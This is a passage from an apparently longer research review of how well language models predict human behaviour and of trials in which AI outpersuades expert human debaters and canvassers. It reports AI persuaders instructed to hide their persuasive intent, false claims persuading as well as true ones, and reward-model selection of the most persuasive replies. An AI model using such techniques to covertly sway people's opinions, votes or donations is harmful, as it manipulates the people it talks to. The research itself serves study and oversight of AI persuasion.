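Developers make commercial chatbots by taking a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and post-training it to be a helpful assistant. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's choices. In Alibaba's Qwen family, base models improved from one generation to the next, but the decline caused by post-training also grew, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training may have this effect because it rewards correct answers, and people often give wrong ones.

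*CogGym* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 unmodified models on 258 experiments, mostly about everyday reasoning. It compared each model's average answers with people's average answers, which is easier than predicting individuals. On experiments presented as text, the best model explained 59% of the variation, out of a possible 93% given the reliability of the human data. Newer and larger models did better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics and coding. Among the open models, newer ones were not clearly better on text after adjusting for size. The newest models tested date from April 2026, so the results don't cover the stronger ones released since.

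Hou made the most direct comparison by giving some of the same tasks to Minitaur, the small version of Centaur, and to Haiku, an unmodified Claude 5.5 model. Lower scores are better. In the two-machine game, Haiku scored 0.390 and Minitaur 0.409, though the test covered only six participants. On choices between options with several features, Haiku scored 0.206 and Minitaur 0.722, which is worse than guessing. Haiku's scores on two language tasks were infinite because it gave zero probability to answers that people chose. An unmodified model has therefore overtaken Minitaur on at least two tasks, but Hou didn't test the full-size Centaur.

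### What a decisive gain would look like

A convincing test would use experiments that researchers ran after the model's training had finished. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the published paper behind 29 of 175 experiments in CogGym. Ying and colleagues found no sign that this improved its predictions, but new experiments would rule out that possibility. The experiments should also come from domains outside the training data, and some participants should repeat them so that researchers can estimate how accurate predictions can get, given that people don't always choose the same way twice.

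Suppose, with invented figures, that guessing scores 0.69 on such a set, the best current model scores 0.60, and the estimated ceiling is 0.40. The model has captured (0.69 − 0.60) / (0.69 − 0.40) = 31% of what is predictable. A score of 0.58 a year later would fit either hypothesis. A score of 0.45 would raise the share to 83%. That would be very hard to reconcile with the limit hypothesis, especially if a general-purpose model achieved it without training on psychology experiments.

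The same gain would be more worrying if the model achieved it on each person's first choice, using only a record of their behaviour in unrelated tasks. Centaur's ability to spot habits would be useless for predicting that choice, and Cross-Centaur's small benefit from personal records suggests that today's models are still far from achieving this.

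## Simulating survey answers, experiments and individual people

Pollsters, marketers and campaign staff care more about opinions and reactions to messages than about moves in a laboratory game. Researchers have tested how well language models predict three things of this kind: how a group's answers are distributed, how much a message or other treatment changes the average answer, and what a particular person will say. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

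Predicting a population's overall opinion, each person's answer and the effect of a message are separate tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. Suppose 60% of a town supports a new tax. A model that picks 60 of 100 simulated residents at random to say yes has reproduced the town's overall opinion. But if each simulated resident stands for a real one, their answers will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on average. Predicting yes for everybody would match 60% of residents but put support at 100%. A model that predicts a leaflet will raise support from 40% to 45% gets the leaflet's effect right if support actually rises from 60% to 65%, even though both of its estimates of support are 20 points too low.

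Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled the real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they estimated the treatment's effect. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers could make the estimates worse.

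### The answers of a group

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) converts 20 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions and records the share of people who picked each option. The datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. A model reads a question and a short description of the group that answered it, then predicts the shares. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

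The score measures how much better a prediction is than giving every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from prediction to people / distance from equal shares to people)

To get the distance, add up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halve the total. If people split 70–30, equal shares are 0.20 away from the truth. A prediction of 62–38 is 0.08 away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.08/0.20) = 60. (In practice the researchers divide by the dataset's average distance, because a question that split people exactly in half would otherwise mean dividing by zero.)

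The best of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than a guess that every answer would get an equal share of responses. Noise probably explains little of the 60-point gap to a perfect score, because people's random changes of mind largely cancel out in a big group. That left a lot of room for improvement, and larger models did score higher. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of points. Extra reasoning time didn't help, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason before answering.

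Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which is part of post-training. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions tuning made predictions worse. For a yes/no question, the turning point works out to a split of about 76 to 24, and close elections and contested policies are more evenly divided than that. The researchers' explanation is that a text predictor learns to give some probability to everything people write, while tuning rewards it for concentrating on a single best response.

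Models predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On questions about Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and jokes, even the best models often did worse than simply predicting that equal shares of people would choose each answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training may stop models from simulating people with such views. If so, the low scores partly reflect that training rather than a lack of knowledge about people, and a developer could raise them by leaving the training out.

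Describing a group more precisely has mixed effects on accuracy. On questions that divide demographic groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.13 points lower when simulating specific groups than when simulating the whole population, and models had the most trouble with groups defined by religious practice. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of a large European survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

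A model can also predict the answers to each survey question well but still simulate implausible people, because real people's answers to different questions are correlated. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSDataBench, a benchmark that tests whether models reproduce these patterns. It compares data from 15 models with seven social surveys on single answers, relationships between traits, and the order of events in people's lives. When given little information, the models tended to reduce the variety of real people to a few simple types.

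*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with an American survey on 52 attitudes and found a similar problem. The simulated people's beliefs were much more strongly correlated with one another than real people's are. A real voter may want both lower taxes and stricter gun laws, but such combinations are presumably too rare among simulated voters. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that no model it tested realistically reproduced the combinations of answers that individual respondents give. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently of the others. That baseline requires real survey data, which a pollster with a new question wouldn't have.

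Newer models still have these weaknesses. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 12 tasks drawn mainly from economic games and personality questionnaires. The best predicted distributions were on average 4.6 times as far from the human data as chance variation between samples would explain. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in people's answers. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93%, but it ranked 18th of the 20 at predicting individuals.

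Groups are harder still to simulate when their members react to one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a set of five interactive games with known human results. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how many points to contribute to a common pool. People start by contributing about half their points, then give less and less. Eight of eleven models matched the human average in the first round, but none did in the tenth, and seven were contributing more by the end than at the start. In another game, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the leading systems may do better.

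### The effect of an experiment

For anyone who wants to influence people, how much a message changes their opinions matters more than what those opinions were. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses to each version of each experiment, and used the difference between the average simulated responses as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, which was at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

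Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the version of the study that later appeared in *Nature*, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 could therefore often pick out the better message, but its predictions didn't show whether that message was worth sending. Correlations were lower on a separate set of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

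A persuader may need to know only how messages rank. Someone with a thousand drafts could use a model's ranking to choose the most promising ones without running a trial. To study a harmful use of this, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone select the most damaging ones from a list.

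Results from other experiments are more mixed. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, such as who receives a message. Personalisation relies on interactions, so these results suggest that GPT-4 was better at choosing one message for the whole public than at matching messages to people.

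GPT-4, released in 2023, reached a correlation of 0.85, which leaves little room for its successors to improve. Effect sizes and interactions would therefore be better tests of whether newer models predict influence more accurately.

### One person's answers

The best-known attempt to simulate specific people is a study by Park and colleagues, which built AI agents from interviews. The agents matched people's answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers when asked again, though predicting the most common answer for everyone would have scored about 75%. Startups have since raised large sums to sell such "digital twins" to market researchers.

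*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a tougher test. The researchers used an existing group of Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and other matters. They gave a language model all of one person's answers and had it respond to new questions as that person's "digital twin". They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and compared each person's responses with their twin's.

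| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers (no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of 500+ answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Random answers already score 0.629, so 0.748 is much less impressive than it looks. Giving the twins the full record produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy over giving them 14 demographic facts. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins captured only about 4% of the variation between people.

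Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they calculated them differently. For each person, they correlated that person's answers with the twin's across many questions. Almost everybody agrees more strongly with "I care about my family" than with "I enjoy being cheated", so a twin can score well this way by giving typical answers. For each question, Peng and colleagues correlated the answers of many people with those of their twins, which measures how well the twins predict differences between people. An advertiser choosing whom to target would need to predict those differences.

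Some benchmarks make individual prediction look more successful than it is because they don't compare language models with simpler methods. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with those of real respondents, using international surveys of more than 480,000 people in over 30 countries. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) objects that SocioBench tests only language models, so its accuracy figures can't show whether these models predict better than simpler methods. The 2026 paper compared language models with conventional statistical models and with a table of each demographic group's usual answers, and found that the language models had no advantage at predicting individuals. This was true for both an American attitude survey and a survey of values in 63 countries.

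Another way to judge a language model is by how much data it replaces. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calculates how many people's data a conventional model would need to match the accuracy of a language model working from a written description of each person. In a long-running survey of American households, the conventional model needed data on about 20 people to match the language model's predictions of hourly wages, and 600 for home ownership. A company with records on thousands of its own customers would probably do better to use those records than a language model.

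In BehaviorBench, information about the person also made more difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 32.4% of answers to a personality questionnaire from demographics, and 48.0% when it could see all the person's other answers. But those other answers came from the same questionnaire, and Peng's twins show that such records may help little when the subject changes.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

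A language model's training data may include text about the survey or experiment that researchers ask it to predict. This problem, called contamination, can make a test measure memory instead of prediction. It can also distort trends across model generations, because newer models may have been trained on more text about an old benchmark.

Hewitt and colleagues checked for contamination using the unpublished studies in their collection, and GPT-4's accuracy remained high. In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reported that GPT-4 had predicted patterns in people's answers months before anyone gave them. So memory can't explain all of the models' success with groups and average effects. Peng and colleagues also used new studies, partly because earlier successes with digital twins came from well-known surveys and experiments that the models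 might have seen.

SimBench is less well protected against contamination. Hu and colleagues argue that contamination matters less when a model predicts a group's overall distribution. But at least one of SimBench's sources, GlobalOpinionQA, already provides its data as group distributions, so a model could have memorised some of them.

If a test has to use a famous experiment, researchers can change it so that the published behavior no longer makes sense. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered game, rejecting earned the second player 40 points, so it made sense to turn down anything less. Only one of the 12 models, the only one with special training in reasoning, set its threshold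 at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which earned it less than rejecting them would have but matched the usual human threshold. It had apparently learned the famous result but not how that result depends on the payoffs.

A newer approach is to collect predictions before the experiment has finished. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites one such project, the Silicon Sample Benchmark, in which models predict a megastudy's results before the organisers reveal them. Repeating this every year with new experiments of the same kind would show whether models' predictions are improving, without memorised results inflating their scores.

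### A separate signal, or general ability again?

Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and at 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. If skill at simulating people follows from general knowledge, a planner who already tracks general ability learns little from a separate benchmark for it.

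That correlation comes from only eight models, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.99. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, so comparing weak models with strong ones will produce a high correlation between almost any two tests. A better check is whether simulation keeps improving as already strong models get stronger. BehaviorBench allows this check because Huang and colleagues gave the same tasks to two OpenAI models released about a year apart.

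| Task | GPT-4.1 (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics contest questions | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Personality answers, from demographics | 29.2% | 32.4% |
| Personality answers, from earlier answers | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| Personality answers, from all other answers | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Error in predicting a player's next move (0 to 100, lower is better) | 18.1 | 22.0 |

The newer model made three-quarters fewer errors on the economics questions but improved by only a few points at predicting questionnaire answers, and it got worse at predicting the next move in a game. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 scored 3.9 points higher than Opus 4.6 when it could see all the other answers but 1.2 points lower when it could see only the earlier ones. Among the strongest models, greater general ability no longer seems to improve predictions of individuals much.

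This is some evidence for the limit hypothesis, but it would be stronger if BehaviorBench had a noise ceiling for individual answers, which would show how much the models could still improve.

Developers can also improve simulation without improving general ability. Huang and colleagues trained two open models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour, separate from the test data. The models' scores rose by 46% to 63% for reproducing the distribution of a group's answers, but by only 4% to 12% for predicting individuals. If a company trained a much larger model this way on private conversations or purchase records, MMLU-Pro scores would not show the improvement in simulation.

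The most useful signal would therefore be the gap between a model's simulation score and the score expected from its general ability. A rise that matches general progress adds little to what a planner already knows. If a model predicted individuals unusually well for its general ability, that would suggest its developer had found better data or a better method.

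## Persuasion trials that set AI against human persuaders

A model that predicts people well may still be unable to change their minds. Researchers measure persuasion directly in trials that have the same basic design as drug trials.

### How a trial works

Participants first rate how strongly they agree with a statement, for example from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, whose members usually chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is how much further the group that talked with a persuader moved than the control group.

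Suppose a trial compares an AI system with human persuaders and gets these average ratings (the figures are invented):

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 46 | 59 | +13 |
| Human persuader | 48 | 55 | +7 |
| Control | 47 | 48 | +1 |

Subtracting the control group's 1-point change gives an effect of 12 points for the AI (13 − 1) and 6 points for the humans (7 − 1), so the AI leads by 6. The control group matters because people's answers can drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and comparing changes instead of final ratings corrects for most of the remaining differences in starting ratings.

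Small trials can't tell good persuaders apart. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of an effect is √(20²/1000 + 20²/1000) = 0.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.8 points either side. With 100 people in each group, it would extend 5.5 points, nearly as much as the AI's lead.

An effect of 12 points on a rating scale is an average, so it can come from everyone moving a little rather than from 12% of people changing sides. If the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, an effect of 12 percentage points means that 12 more people in every 100 did it.

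### Rough parity up to 2025

Early trials found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a lead of half a point.

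The results behind the average varied a lot, and an estimated 76% of that variation came from real differences between the studies, not chance. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message and five used a conversation. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the topics included vaccination, propaganda and quiz questions. Some studies measured changes in opinion, while others only measured how effective people thought a message was.

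Hölbling and colleagues couldn't establish which of these differences mattered. The AI model, the format and the topic each had no significant effect when tested separately. Tested together, they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But a statistical model with that many adjustable terms will fit 12 results well almost regardless of whether those factors matter, and this one also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4.

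One of the seven studies found a clear win for AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. The gap was wider when the partner argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). Claude's influence, unlike the humans', faded over repeated questions.

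The human persuaders in that study were ordinary members of an online panel. Experienced debaters did better against an older model in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, debated 20 of them in a total of 100 debates. Independent raters gave it 51.2% of the wins, roughly a draw, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. However, convincing a judge that you won a debate is a different task from changing the mind of the person you are talking to.

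### The 2026 trials against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then ran the most demanding comparison so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, supported the work. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

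The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The researchers told all the AI persuaders to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that Hackenburg and other colleagues had found most effective in a 2025 study of almost 77,000 people.

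The human opponents became progressively stronger, from 132 randomly chosen laypeople to 87 laypeople who had won through a four-round persuasion tournament, and then to 56 elite debaters, including competitors from the world championships. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and cash bonuses of £1,000 were available. The debaters also practised with real participants for about an hour and a half. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

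The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Its average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's, and the canvassers' was 5.9 points smaller in their own experiment. Neither expertise nor individual talent seemed to help much. The researchers estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed from the group's average by only about 0.7 points, and they found no individual who did better than the AI.

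They then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have said at important moments in their own conversations. After coaching, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The AI wrote much longer messages than the debaters and sent them almost instantly. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write messages about as long as a debater's and take about as long to reply.

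The delay was easy to impose, but the models didn't reliably obey instructions about length. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day, so that the average would end up where they wanted it:

new target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × AI's average so far) / (1 − share of data collected)

For example, if debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of the data, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6 = 44 words.

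| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | – |

With these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between AI and people.

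So the AI's lead over the experts seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a given time. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more. The chat program also disabled pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs, which might close some of the gap.

The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this result reassuring. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of will depend on what someone can reasonably claim about the world. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner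 of making things up when more of that partner's claims were false.

### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change a rating on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

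People who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. Claude was therefore more than three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Canvassers normally work face to face, and typing to strangers may have kept them from using much of their skill. Although the stakes were tiny, this is the best evidence so far that AI can beat professionals at getting people to do something.

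Researchers at AISI and several universities had already tested whether AI could get people to take a political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The models were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

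A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so these figures don't show that AI is better than people at getting signatures. But the researchers also reviewed other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that their own effects were similar or larger.

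The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it (16.2 points). A strategy that let the model combine all the others was the best for getting signatures (23.7 points). Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

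Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that trials measuring only attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. This is plausible, but the correlations behind it are imprecise. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. With only 15 combinations of model and prompt, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. The correlation of 0.18 in the second experiment is even less certain because it comes from only eight strategies.

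### Voting intentions

In December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of chatbot conversations about real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

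The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in earlier presidential elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in the US because Americans had already heard so much about Trump that the chatbots could tell them little new.

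In an email to news agency AFP, quoted in The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand also pointed out that voting intentions aren't the same as votes. Nobody checked how the participants eventually voted, and the study compared chatbots with adverts instead of human canvassers. It therefore shows that AI can be better than campaign adverts at changing stated preferences when people have agreed to a conversation.

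### How long the effects last

Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect in the American voter study remained a month later. The petition study had no follow-up.

The expert trials have the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

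These results should discourage anyone who hopes to change a person's outlook with one conversation. They matter less to a campaign that can talk to voters the week before an election, or to a fundraiser who needs only one decision. A chatbot that people use every day could repeat its arguments, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude became less influential as the questions went on, but it was arguing for wrong answers about half the time.

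### Reading the results as a trend

Between 2025 and 2026, AI went from roughly matching human persuaders in these trials to clearly beating them. The study designs and the human opponents also changed, so the shift is not a reliable measure of how fast the models improved. The earlier studies relied heavily on single messages from GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the later ones used conversations and prompts that researchers already knew to be effective. The human opponents were at first the writers of existing health messages, then paid laypeople, and then champion debaters.

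The topic alone can change the result severalfold. A voter study in *Nature* found shifts of less than 4 points in the American presidential race, but Vargiu and Nai report double-digit shifts when the same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. A developer that wanted a low persuasion score could get one by testing persuasion about famous politicians.

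A proper series of trials would use the same issues, prompts and type of participant each year, and would retest an old model with downloadable weights alongside the new ones. If the old model's effect fell from 10 points to 8, people would have become harder to persuade, and the new models' scores would need adjusting.

Comparing AI with the best available humans has also become less useful for measuring progress now that AI wins. Another win in 2027 would be about equally likely whether or not models had improved, so it would be almost no evidence of improvement. The effect measured against a control group would be more informative because it can keep rising. But even a large rise wouldn't show that models understood people better if they had simply made more claims.

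When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. If a new model beat them by several points under the same limits, saying more couldn't explain its lead. It would have to be choosing better things to say, or matching them better to each listener, which is much closer to what the tractability hypothesis predicts.

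## Whether AI persuades by understanding the listener

An AI system could be more persuasive than humans in two ways. It might infer enough about the listener to choose the argument most likely to persuade them. Or it might have little information about the listener but produce relevant claims so fast that some are bound to work. Only the first would be strong evidence that the system is good at modelling people.

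In the 2026 expert trials, AI lost its lead over coached debaters once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. This result fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because shorter messages also leave less room for tailoring. A more direct test is to tell the AI something about the listener and measure how much more persuasive it becomes.

### What makes a model more persuasive

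Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran this test in three experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the listener, so they could compare the effects of all four on the same scale.

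| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, possibly chance |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

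The gain from computing power is an average across models of very different sizes. Among commercial models alone, bigger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart. The researchers treated them as equal in size, but their persuasiveness differed by 3.50 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's changes to post-training therefore probably mattered more than size.

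A reward model is an AI system that scores another AI system's replies. The researchers trained theirs on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how each person's opinion had changed, so it could estimate that change before a conversation ended. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as the older GPT-4o's.

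The researchers tried three methods of personalisation, or adapting a message to facts known or inferred about its recipient. The simplest gave the model the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The others added nine more facts, including age, education, party and how much the issue mattered to them. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than one point.

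Two of the eight strategies in the experiments depend heavily on understanding the listener. Deep canvassing begins by asking about the person's views, and moral reframing ties the argument to their core values. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. However, a nine-minute conversation may be too short for deep canvassing, since it begins with listening.

### How much the number of claims explains

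Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

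The number of claims doesn't fully explain the reward model's effect, though. With it, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The rest presumably came from better replies. The reward model was predicting how people would react, so its success is some evidence that AI becomes more persuasive when it predicts people better. But personal information hardly improved its choices, which suggests that it had mostly learned what persuades people in general.

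A model without a profile of the listener can still respond to what the person types. The 0.43-point gain from personalisation measures only what the profile adds to that, so its small size also doesn't show that models persuade without using information about the listener.

In the later expert trials, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their conversation partner. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies lowered its ratings for making strong arguments and for teaching the listener something by about 11.8 points each, while its rating for making people feel understood fell by 6.8 points. This fits the view that the AI's advantage came mainly from the information it provided, but people may not know what persuaded them.

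The researchers suggest several reasons why making more claims might persuade people better. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may make the case look strong. More claims also make it more likely that the listener will hear one that suits them. If this last reason is right, the AI persuades partly by offering many arguments, so it doesn't need to know which one will suit the listener.

These findings all concern opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action, although facts about what an action would achieve seem to help. The number of claims may therefore explain less about how AI gets people to act than about how it changes their opinions.

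### Persuasiveness and accuracy

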